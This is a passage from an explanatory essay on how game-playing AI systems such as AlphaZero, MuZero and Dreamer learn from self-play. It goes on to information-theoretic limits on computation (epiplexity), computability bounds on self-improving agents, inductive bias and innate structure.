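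AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero differ in some details. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move and switched to a new network only after the new one had won 55% of test games against the old one. Because the Go board is symmetrical, it could also rotate and reflect each position to get eight training examples from one. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training, continuously updated a single network, and did not use symmetry, which would not work in chess because pawns only move forward.

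### How strong the programs became

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that after 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, DeepMind played the two programs against each other under the conditions of the Lee Sedol games, with two hours of thinking time. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games using 4 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while the older program used 48.

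This result does not isolate the effect of leaving out human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a simpler search. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used nearly the same method but started from human games and some hand-made features. After 40 days and 29 million games of self-play, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. DeepMind also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture purely to predict human moves. This network predicted those moves better than the self-taught one did, but the self-taught one became the stronger player within a day.

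On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had a rating of 3,739. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 after 40 days of training. After three hours, it focused on capturing stones, as human beginners do, and after 19 hours it had learned the basics of surrounding territory and keeping groups of stones alive. It discovered several of the standard corner sequences that Go players study, but later played new variations of its own more often.

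AlphaZero trained separately for each game, with the same settings apart from the amount of random noise that made it explore unusual moves. The 2017 results were:

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Opponent | Stockfish 8 | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero (3 days' training) |
| Won, drawn, lost | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

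Stockfish and Elmo were champion computer programs. Over many years, people had refined the rules Stockfish uses to evaluate positions, and it examined 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined 80,000. During training, AlphaZero rediscovered the twelve most common human openings and played each of them often.

AlphaZero learned chess without human examples, but it used far more experience than any human player could have. It played 44 million games in training, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. The training lasted nine hours, but DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games. That comes to 45,000 chip-hours, or about five years on a single chip.

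The chess match also drew complaints about its conditions. Each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions, and it had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. DeepMind responded in the 2018 version of the paper, published in *Science*, with a 1,000-game match in which each side had three hours plus fifteen seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six, which makes it hard to attribute the first result to the settings. However, researchers later found ways to beat strong Go programs that had trained similarly.

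Even search during training is optional. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a program trained without human games or search. It reached roughly AlphaGo's level in five months on seven graphics processors (GPUs). That level is well below AlphaGo Zero's, but a university department could afford the hardware.

### Learning without the rules

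AlphaZero's search uses the rules in three ways: to work out the position after a move, to find the legal moves, and to recognise the end of a game. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and his colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2019, replaces all of these with a model that it learns. The model has three parts:

$$s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t) \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

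The function $h$ turns the observations so far, such as recent board positions, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible move $a^k$ and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The function $f$ takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does from a position. The search runs much as before, except that it moves from one hidden state to the next and uses no actual board position beyond the current one.

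To train the model, the program takes part of a recorded game and runs $g$ through the next five moves that the players made. At every step it compares the predicted probabilities with those from the search, the predicted value with the outcome, and the predicted reward with the real one. The hidden state does not have to resemble a chessboard, so the model can leave out anything that does not help with these three predictions.

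MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. In Go, its learned model did as well as the exact rules even when DeepMind let it search for up to ten seconds a move, a hundred times as long as in training. The same method set a record on 57 Atari video games, with a median score about twenty times a human tester's. It trained on 20 billion frames per game, or roughly ten years of play. More search helped much less in Atari than in Go, and going beyond about 100 simulations a move did not help, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate.

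MuZero still relied on software that enforced each game's rules, gave it the list of legal moves in the current position, and reported the result. It learned the rules by playing with this feedback, which was always correct.

### Why games suit the method

The rules of a board game are exact and complete, so a program's practice games are the same as real ones. They are also very fast to play and wear out no equipment. AlphaZero played more than 1,300 games of chess a second. The rules determine the result of every game exactly, so a program can't be credited with a win without actually winning.

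Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who plays only against champions loses every time, so she can learn little from the results about which of her moves were better. A randomly initialized network that plays against a copy of itself wins about half the time, however badly it plays, and its opponent improves as it does.

Tasks outside games rarely have all these advantages. A robot has to practise in real time and can damage itself. Software can run quickly, but a test suite may miss errors. An essay has no final score. Even among games, chess and Go are convenient because both players can see the whole board. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that their method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

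### StarCraft and Minecraft

StarCraft II, in which players gather resources and build armies in real time, lacks some of these advantages. Most of the map is hidden, a game takes thousands of steps, and at each step there are around $10^{26}$ possible actions. A program that acts at random is very unlikely to build a working army, let alone win. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) therefore began by imitating 971,000 recorded games between human players. Imitation alone made it better than about 84% of ranked players.

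Reinforcement learning then raised this to 99.8%. StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, so a program that trains only against its latest copy may keep forgetting how to beat older strategies. AlphaStar instead trained against a league that included earlier versions of itself and specialised opponents trained to find weaknesses. DeepMind also penalised it throughout for straying too far from human play, and it was much weaker when the researchers left out the human data. AlphaStar supports the case for learning by experience, but its reinforcement learning started from a program that had already learned from human examples.

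Finding a diamond in Minecraft is hard because a player must first collect wood, make tools, mine stone, smelt iron and so on, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, the first program to learn to do this from scratch without human data. It has three neural networks: a world model that learns to predict what will happen after each action, a critic that estimates future reward, and an actor that chooses the actions. The actor and critic train on sequences generated by the world model rather than on the game itself.

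Each imagined sequence is only 16 steps long, less than a second of play, and the critic estimates the rewards that would come after it. Dreamer's world model also has to reconstruct the screen image, whereas MuZero's has to predict only what matters for choosing a move. When Hafner and colleagues stopped either reconstruction or reward-related predictions from shaping the model's internal representation, they found that Dreamer depended mainly on reconstruction, which needs no reward.

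Dreamer found a diamond in all ten training runs within 100 million steps, or about 2,800 full half-hour episodes. Each run took nine days on a single GPU. An earlier program, OpenAI's VPT, needed 720 GPUs for nine days, as well as recordings of people playing. The comparison is not quite fair because VPT used an ordinary keyboard and mouse, while Dreamer could craft a tool with a single command. Hafner and colleagues also made blocks break faster, since a program that picks its actions partly at random would almost never hold a button down for hundreds of steps.

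People also supplied a ladder of rewards. Dreamer received one for each of twelve items on the way to the diamond, the first time it obtained that item in an episode. These mattered a great deal. Its calculations multiply future reward by 0.997 for every step of delay, so a reward 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps, away counts for

$$0.997^{24{,}000} < 10^{-31}$$

of its full value. At the beginning of an episode the diamond itself therefore has practically no influence, and the closer rewards have to lead the program towards it. Dreamer had no human demonstrations, but it did have a list of milestones from people who knew how to get a diamond.

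Dreamer 4, unlike its predecessor, learned from human data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents it as the first program to get diamonds in Minecraft purely from recordings, without practicing in the game. The recordings were 2,500 hours of people playing, according to the updated survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Dreamer 4 was solving a different problem, so its use of human data isn't evidence that the earlier method had failed. Learning from recordings is useful for robots, for instance, because their practice is slow and risky. But the choice suggests that researchers still use human data when they have it and experience is hard to get.

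### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, thinks the whole field should shift from imitating people to learning from experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton argued that a system that imitates people can learn what they already know but cannot get far beyond it, and that good human data is running out. They want agents that keep learning for months or years from the consequences of their own actions. The rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as exam results, energy use or a person's heart rate, instead of a human judge's opinion of an answer. Silver and Sutton predicted that experience would eventually provide much more to learn from than people ever have.

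AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more, using a proof checker to verify them. This is good evidence that experience can multiply a stock of human knowledge a thousandfold, but weaker evidence that a system could do without that knowledge. Most subjects also lack a verifier as exact as a proof checker.

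Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. He told WIRED that human data is like a fossil fuel that provided a wonderful shortcut, and that self-taught systems are like a renewable source, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*. The company aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". By April 2026 it had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, with no established product, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, and in September *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company had hired several more veterans of the field. As of early October 2026 it does not seem to have published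 any research results.

Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he dismisses current deep learning as "weak and inefficient" and hopes eventually to build a trillion-parameter agent that can learn and plan as events unfold while drawing only 20 watts. The lab starts from what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that the agent's knowledge will always be approximate. The agent therefore has to keep updating its knowledge, and they want it to do so without storing old experience and training on it again. This differs considerably from AlphaZero, which had an exact simulator, and from MuZero and Dreamer, which trained repeatedly on stored experience. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer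 Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, described Oak Lab as in its earliest stages, so a lack of results would be little evidence against the idea.

The strongest general systems of 2026 are all language models that start from human text. Most train primarily on enormous amounts of material from the internet, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. Their developers then use reinforcement learning to improve them, especially in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Because they learn from human examples first, they resemble the AlphaGo of 2016 more than AlphaGo Zero.

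Silver can reply that AlphaGo's human games also looked necessary until DeepMind removed them a year later. But Go had exact rules that could replace those games. Nobody has written such rules for most of what language models do, and the nearest substitute is a person's judgment of the result. Some human knowledge is also a matter of convention, which a system could not learn from experience that didn't involve people. Two copies of a program might well invent a word for "horse" if they needed one, but they would have no reason to choose the English word.

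## Where does the knowledge come from if nobody supplies it?

A trained copy of AlphaZero holds megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. It got all of this from the rules of chess and a training program, both fairly short, without using any human games. Two standard results of information theory seem to rule this out, because they imply that processing cannot add information.

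One is the data processing inequality:

$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

Here $W$ is a fact that someone wants to know, $X$ is the data she has collected, and $Y$ is anything she computes from $X$ alone. The mutual information $I(X;W)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces her uncertainty about $W$. Suppose $W$ is whether it rained in Paris on one day in 1850, and $X$ is a smudged diary. A historian can transcribe, translate or analyse the diary however she likes, but the result, $Y$, will contain no more information about the rain than the diary does. AlphaZero collected no data from outside, so by this measure its weights contain no information about anything.

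Kolmogorov complexity has a similar limit:

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

The string $x$ is the starting material, and $f$ is a procedure that turns it into another string. $K$ is the length of the shortest program for each, and $c$ is the small, fixed amount of code needed to join the two programs. Let $x$ be the rules of chess and $f$ the training procedure, with all its random choices generated from one fixed number. Then $f(x)$ is the trained network. The rules and the procedure are enough to reproduce that network exactly, so its complexity is at most about the length of a short program, however large its file is.

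Both results are proven, and AlphaZero violates neither. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the results don't capture what AlphaZero learned because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Given the rules of chess, such an observer would gain nothing from the trained network, because she could compute it immediately. Anyone else would need thousands of chip-hours. Similarly, the number 8,051 already contains all the information about its prime factors, but most people would still learn something from being told that they are 83 and 97.

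### Structure and noise

Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure that depends on the observer's computing time. It divides data into a part that she can learn and a part that looks random to her. Let $T$ be the time limit, and consider every program $P$ that can work out, within $T$ steps, how probable any possible data set is. The cost of describing the data $X$ with the help of $P$ is

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

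The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits it takes to specify the data for someone who already has the program, and it is small if the program gives high probabilities to the data that actually occur. If $P^*$ is the program with the lowest total cost, then

$$S_T(X) = |P^*| \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right]$$

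$S_T$ is the epiplexity, the amount of structure in the data worth learning, and $H_T$ is the time-bounded entropy, the amount of information that remains unpredictable.

Suppose that the data consist of a million bits and the observer has time to run any of three programs:

| Program | Its length | Bits still needed for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin flip | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
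| Knows the main patterns | 50,000 | 600,000 | 650,000 |
| Knows many rare patterns too | 400,000 | 500,000 | 900,000 |

The middle program gives the shortest total description, so the epiplexity is 50,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 600,000 bits. The rare patterns are real, but describing them takes more bits than it saves. If the data were real coin flips, the top program would give the shortest description, with almost no epiplexity and a million bits of entropy. A million alternating 0s and 1s would have very little of either.

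Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities by training neural networks. At step $i$ the network $P_i$ meets a new piece of data $Z_i$, and its loss, $\log_2 1/P_i(Z_i)$, is the number of bits by which that piece surprised it. After $M$ steps, the epiplexity is roughly

$$\sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \left(\log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right)$$

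On a graph of the loss during training, this is the area between the curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 1 bit per symbol to 0.6 over 500,000 symbols and then stays flat, the area is half of 0.4 times 500,000, or 100,000 bits. With random data the curve never falls, and with very simple data it falls almost at once, so the area is small in both cases.

This method rests partly on a heuristic argument. A more rigorous method trains a second network on samples from the first and adds up the differences between their predictions, but it takes two to ten times as long. The faster method typically gives estimates several times larger, although the two mostly rank data sets in the same order. The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing data sets than as absolute amounts. They also depend on the kind of network used, because a different kind might find a shorter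 program.

### Computation can create randomness

Finzi and colleagues proved that a fixed procedure can greatly increase time-bounded entropy. Their example is a pseudorandom generator, a program $G$ that stretches a short random key of $k$ bits into a much longer string of $n$ bits. It counts as secure if no program that runs in a reasonable time (technically, polynomial time) can tell the long string from true coin flips, except with a tiny advantage $\varepsilon$. Let $\Delta$ be the time-bounded entropy of the long string minus that of the key, for an observer with the same limit on time. The theorem is

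$$\Delta > (n - k) - (n\varepsilon + c)$$

where $c$ is a fixed constant.

If the generator turns 256 bits into a million, the gain is nearly all of the 999,744 extra bits. An observer with unlimited time could try every key until one reproduced the string, and for her there would still be only 256 bits. For an observer who can't do this, a short program has produced almost a million bits of something unpredictable. (The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.)

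This shows that the classical laws do not hold for observers with limited time, but it doesn't explain AlphaZero. The new bits are noise, and Finzi and colleagues also proved that the generator's output has almost no epiplexity. Their only general theorem about structure is much weaker, showing that some data sets have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size, which is on the order of 20 bits for a million bits of data. The case that computation creates large amounts of structure therefore depends on experiments.

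### Three rules for a row of cells

The clearest experiment uses elementary cellular automata. Each consists of a row of cells that contain 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations of three values, so a list of eight answers specifies the whole rule. The number of a rule is simply its list read as a binary number:

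| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 54 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Finzi and colleagues started from random rows of 64 cells and ran each rule for 1,000 steps, so that the row settled into its typical behaviour, and then for 48 more. Language-model networks of various sizes were given the row from before those 48 steps and had to predict the row after them. The estimates are for 100 million symbols of output. Since the rule and the earlier row determine the later one, an observer with unlimited time would find nothing unpredictable in any of the three data sets.

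- **Rule 15** produced little entropy and little epiplexity. Each cell becomes the opposite of its left neighbour, so 48 steps move the row 48 places along and the reversals cancel out. The networks learned this quickly, and then there was nothing more to learn.
- **Rule 30** produced the maximum entropy and no epiplexity. The loss did not fall however long the networks trained. To them, the output looked like coin flips.
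- **Rule 54** produced a moderate amount of entropy and a lot of epiplexity. The loss kept falling slowly as training continued.

Rules 30 and 54 differ in only two of their eight entries and take the same amount of computation to run. So neither the length of a program nor its running time determines how much there is to learn from its output. Finzi and colleagues suggest that people who generate artificial training data should choose procedures that are hard to reverse. That excludes rule 15 but allows rule 30, which is hard to reverse, so following the advice does not guarantee that the output has any structure.

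A network can learn more from Rule 54 because small patterns form in the row, travel along it and collide in regular ways. A network that recognises these patterns can often predict where they will end up without working through every step. Finzi and colleagues tested this with 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly, and others wrote out 16 stages on the way. With little computation, direct prediction worked better, and the estimated epiplexity rose at first, probably because the networks were learning more kinds of pattern and collision. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the networks that wrote out the stages suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. These networks had probably learned to apply the rule repeatedly, which takes a short program but a lot of computation.

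Chess seems to work similarly. AlphaZero doesn't have time to examine every continuation, so it needs a large network full of approximate knowledge about which positions are good. In this sense, much of its knowledge substitutes for computation it doesn't have time to do. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a related point: simulated market crises can teach a risk model how crises develop because the model receives only the course of each simulation, but the epiplexity can collapse if someone gives the model the simulator's code. The results for rule 54 suggest that this happens only if the model also has time to run the code.

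A learner can acquire skills that the source of its data never used. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave the example of a murder mystery. A model that correctly predicts the murderer's name must have worked it out from the clues, while the author may have chosen the murderer first and planted the clues afterwards. In a small test, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences from a table of probabilities and showed a network only part of the table. The network learned to use that part and to estimate the rest from the sequence, although the program that generated the data never estimated anything. This is some evidence against Silver and Sutton's view that imitating people cannot take a system far beyond them, but a table with eight symbols is much simpler than human writing.

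High epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure will help with a particular task. Finzi and colleagues warn of this, and one of their chess experiments illustrates it. They trained some networks on records that listed a game's moves followed by the final position, and others on the same records with the position first. Predicting the moves from the final position is harder than the reverse, and the position-first order gave higher epiplexity. After further training, the position-first networks were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which rules of the same type as rule 54 were the most helpful preparation for other tasks. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) used an approximation of epiplexity as a training goal and likewise found that a criterion for extracting structure does not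 necessarily make that structure useful.

### What has to come from outside

Everything true about chess strategy follows from the rules, so a program can find it by computation alone. Most knowledge is of facts that could have been otherwise, such as the height of a mountain or whether it rained in Paris in 1850. A system can learn these facts only through observation, either its own or someone else's.

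A simple argument makes this precise. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, considers two situations, $w_0$ and $w_1$, that look identical to a system but call for different answers. Let $v(w)$ be everything the system has observed, including its seed and all its stored reasoning. If $v(w_0) = v(w_1)$, then for any procedure $f$

$$f(v(w_0)) = f(v(w_1))$$

so the system gives the same answer in both situations and is wrong in one of them. Better reasoning does not help, nor does unlimited computing time. Suppose that a person has privately chosen one of two goals, and nothing else the system can observe depends on her choice. The system cannot reliably find out which goal it is unless she provides the information, though a single truthful message is enough to settle it for good.

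The data processing inequality still limits what a system can learn by computation alone. Breaking the code of an encrypted letter adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it may tell the reader a great deal. If someone burned the only copy and no trace of its contents remains, no computation can recover them. Computation can help a system get closer to the limit set by its observations, but it can't raise that limit.

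Lu gives a small example of both kinds of knowledge. A teacher secretly chooses some of the last three positions in a binary number. When a learner proposes a number, the teacher answers 1 if an odd number of the digits in the chosen positions are 1s, and 0 otherwise. There are eight possible choices. The learner asks about 3 and 5 and gets the answers 0 and 1, so the teacher must have chosen either the last two positions or only the third from last.

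| Number | In binary | Answer if the teacher chose the last two digits | Answer if the teacher chose the third from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 0 |

If the learner now asks about 6, the reply will be 1 in either case, so she could have worked it out herself. Asking about 1 tells her which of the two possibilities is correct, and she can then answer correctly for every number without the teacher. Lu proved that no method can guarantee this with fewer than three questions, however the learner revises her way of asking. The learner's reasoning can help her avoid wasted questions and extend three answers to infinitely many numbers, but the three bits have to come from the teacher.

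### Verifiers and environments

A similar distinction applies to the feedback that a self-improving system receives. A proof checker such as the one AlphaProof used tests whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Its results contain no information about the outside world, and a system with enough time could do the checking itself. The checker makes learning more reliable, because later training builds on earlier successes and a system that accepted its own false proofs would learn from them. Models that train on their own unfiltered output can get steadily worse, a problem known as model collapse. As Lu points out, a sound checker guarantees that the answers it accepts are correct, but not that the system's search will ever find one.

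An environment can provide facts that the system had no way to compute. When a robot tries to pick up a cup, the result depends on how slippery the cup is, so a touch sensor's success signal provides information about the cup as well as a score for the attempt. A yes-or-no signal carries at most one bit, whereas a camera image of the cup sliding out of the gripper may carry much more.

The rules of chess can belong to either category. AlphaZero had them in its program from the start, so it could learn only their consequences from finished games. MuZero did not have them in its search and had to learn them from software that enforced them, so for MuZero they were facts about an environment. Once it had learned a model of the game, it could do much of the rest by computation, as AlphaZero did. Training robots in a simulator is a mixed case. Practice there can reveal many consequences of the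 physical laws the designers programmed, but not whether a real floor has the friction they chose.

How much a system could discover by improving itself without new outside data depends largely on the field. In mathematics and board games, the axioms or rules already determine the answers, and the main constraint on finding them is computing power. In medicine or engineering, more computation can get more out of existing data, but at some point the system needs new measurements, which take time however fast it computes.

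### The limits of rewriting oneself

Lu examined whether a system that can also rewrite its own program could get round such limits, using the theory of computability, which asks what programs can do in principle. Let $A$ stand for the resources that a system may consult, such as a database, and let $\mathcal{C}(A)$ be the set of all yes-or-no tasks that some program with access to $A$ can answer correctly for every input. If a system starts with $A$ and revises itself using only $A$, any task that the whole process can decide was already in $\mathcal{C}(A)$.

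The system's program, its memory and the part that proposes improvements are all finite pieces of text, and each revision is a computation on that text. One fixed program can therefore simulate the whole history by starting with the original system, carrying out each rewrite, and running the version that results. This works even if the system repeatedly replaces the part that proposes improvements, because each replacement is more text for the simulator to run. So a program that never changes could decide anything that the self-rewriting system can. In particular, neither can solve the halting problem for programs with access to $A$, which is to tell for every such program whether it will ever stop.

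The theorem has several assumptions:

- The tasks have exact answers, and the system must be right on every input. Being right 99% of the time doesn't count.
- There is no limit on time or memory.
- Every revision is itself a computation from $A$. If test results, documents or people's advice come in from outside, they count as a further resource $E$, and the limit becomes the set of tasks that programs with both $A$ and $E$ can decide.
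- The process is deterministic. A source of true randomness counts as an outside resource.

The result is much less restrictive than it sounds because it puts no limit on time or memory. Even with no outside resources, $\mathcal{C}(A)$ contains every task that an ordinary computer could perform with enough time and storage. Turing's child machine and the adult mind it grows into could both belong to the same class, as could AlphaZero before and after training. Like the inequality for Kolmogorov complexity, the theorem ignores how much time and memory a computation takes, so it leaves out most of what people mean by improvement. Lu says explicitly that it does not limit practical progress.

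A system that can solve some problem slowly could store its answers in a table and look them up later. As the table grows, the system can answer more questions immediately, although every answer was computable from the start. A better program can also finish tasks that would previously have taken longer than the age of the universe, so the user gets answers that were previously available only in principle.

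Lu also measured how much revision sped up a task the learner could already do, using a larger version of the guessing game with twelve hidden bits. Every learner needed twelve questions to finish, but good early questions could settle the most common inputs sooner. When the common inputs changed, a learner with a fixed list of questions had settled 9% of cases, averaged over the course of the game and weighted by how often each case came up. A learner that kept revising its list settled 50%. A simple method that never rewrote itself, but chose each new question using a sample of current inputs, settled 53% with about a thirteenth as many of the main calculations.

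## How much has to be built in at the start?

Data alone never determine what a learner should conclude from them. Take a sequence that begins 2, 4, 8. The next number is 16 if each term doubles the last, 14 if the gaps grow by two each time, and 32 if each term is the product of the two before it. All of these rules fit the data perfectly, and so do infinitely many others. The formula

$$f(n) = n^2 - n + 2 + c\,(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)$$

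gives 2, 4 and 8 for $n = 1, 2, 3$ whatever the value of $c$, and its fourth term is $14 + 6c$. That is 14 when $c$ is 0 and 32 when $c$ is 3, and a suitable $c$ will produce any other number.

Most people answer 16 because they preferred some kinds of rule to others before they saw the numbers. Researchers use the term "inductive bias" for the assumptions that lead a learner to favour some generalisations over others that fit the same data. A learner with no bias would have no reason to say 16 rather than 5. More data would not help it, since a longer formula of the same kind can match any thousand terms and then continue with any number. Solomonoff's preference for short programs is an inductive bias, and so is convolution, which assumes that a cat looks the same wherever it appears in a picture.

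### Learning without assumptions

David Wolpert formalized this point in 1996 with his no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose a learner sees the correct labels, 0 or 1, for some cases and has to guess the rest. Wolpert proved that every learner gets exactly 50% of the unseen cases right, averaged over all possible ways of labelling them.

For example, suppose a doctor knows which of her first two patients have a disease and has to guess about two more. With 1 for disease and 0 for no disease, those two could be 00, 01, 10 or 11. If she guesses 11, she gets 0, 1, 1 or 2 right, an average of one across the four possibilities. Any other guess gives the same four scores in a different order, so studying the first two patients more carefully doesn't raise her average.

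The theorem counts only unseen cases and treats every labelling as equally likely. In a world like that, what happened to the first two patients really would say nothing about the next two. Some researchers have taken the theorem to mean that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that this does not follow, because nearly all the tasks in Wolpert's average are pure noise. For a random string $x$ of $n$ bits,

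$$P\big(K(x) \le n - k\big) \le 2^{1-k}$$

so at most about one string in 500,000 has a description even 20 bits shorter than itself. Real data are very different. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on a range of data sets and used them to compress the labels. Anyone who has the network needs only enough extra bits to correct its predictions. Even with the size of the network added, the total was well below the cost of listing the labels for most of the tables they tried, and also for two collections of photographs.

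They then tested whether data from different subjects share the same kind of structure. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and gave the pictures to convolutional networks. The position of a pixel in these pictures means nothing, so the assumption that makes convolution useful for photographs doesn't hold. The networks did well anyway, and a mathematical bound based only on the simplicity of their solutions accounted for most of their accuracy.

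Part of this preference for simplicity exists before training. Goldblum and colleagues had GPT-2 language models with random parameters generate ten-digit sequences of 0s and 1s. Repetitive sequences like 0101010101 were exponentially more common than complicated ones. Training on human text strengthened the preference.

A single learner can serve many problems if it can represent complicated rules but prefers simple ones. This bias may also take very little space to write down. Specifying one model design out of 100 million takes at most 27 bits, and Goldblum and colleagues mention a good vision network whose code fits in 280 characters, though finding such a design can take researchers decades.

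None of this refutes Wolpert, because a preference for simplicity is an assumption about the world and would mislead in some possible worlds. It also isn't the best assumption for every problem. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers do a limited amount of computation for each input and therefore fail on some problems that a short program solves. A learner with stronger assumptions usually needs fewer examples but can learn fewer things, and Hall lists this trade-off among the arguments against unlimited self-improvement.

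### What people gave AlphaZero

The psychologist Gary Marcus examined DeepMind's claim to have started from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

where $a$ stands for built-in algorithms, $r$ for built-in ways of representing things, $k$ for built-in knowledge and $e$ for experience. In a true blank slate $r$ and $k$ would be zero, and $a$ would be something minimal, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. He found much more than that in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero:

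- **Tree search.** The programmers wrote the Monte Carlo search, and neither program learned it.
- **Convolution.** The layers assume that a pattern of stones means much the same wherever it appears on the board.
- **The game.** Both programs had the rules and the structure of the board from the start.
- **Symmetry.** DeepMind built in AlphaGo Zero's rotations and reflections of the board. Leaving them out for chess took knowledge of chess.

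The list of domain knowledge that Silver and colleagues published for AlphaZero includes much of the same knowledge. It adds that they scaled the random exploration to the typical number of legal moves and declared very long games of chess and shogi drawn, and they state that they used no other domain knowledge. The list contains no openings, piece values or advice about good positions, so none of it was expert strategy. Marcus objects to the phrase "without human knowledge", though he does not claim that expert strategy was built in. He has a point, since ten of the seventeen people who wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper had already worked on AlphaGo, another was a European Go champion, and what they knew about computer Go went into the design.

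Marcus also compared AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier Atari program, which had no rules, no tree search and no representation of the game beyond the pixels, the score and the joystick's moves. He suspected that the Atari program would fail at Go, and concluded that AlphaGo Zero was better partly because it had more built in. He also expected that a system for both kinds of game would need more built in than either program. Nearly two years later, MuZero learned both kinds with one method that had less built in than AlphaZero, although it kept the tree search. QZero succeeded at Go without search in training, which suggests that even the tree search saves effort but isn't indispensable.

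Marcus has a stronger case when he argues that the success of a small seed in board games is weak evidence that an equally small one would work for everything else. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, describes AlphaZero's achievement as general learning "albeit limited to three games", and notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. For each game, people had to supply new rules and a new input format, and training began again from random numbers. A person who knows Go can try a smaller board, or play to lose, without starting over.

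Marcus proposed ten candidates for what to build in for general intelligence, including objects, causality, and sets and places. Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks, told him in a debate that none of them had to be innate, though LeCun had written in 1989 that generalisation improves as the amount of built-in knowledge goes up. Marcus admitted that his positive case was weaker than his criticism, because nobody had systematically searched for the built-in knowledge that helps most across many tasks.

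### The genome as a seed

Animals are the best evidence that a lot of innate structure can be useful. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) notes that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Different species of deer mice dig differently shaped burrows, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, not from clever learning. Learning is still useful for facts that change too quickly for evolution. An animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit grows.

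The genome can't simply list the connections of a large brain. The human genome has about $3 \times 10^9$ nucleotides, each of which can be one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits:

$$3 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} \approx 0.75 \text{ gigabytes}$$

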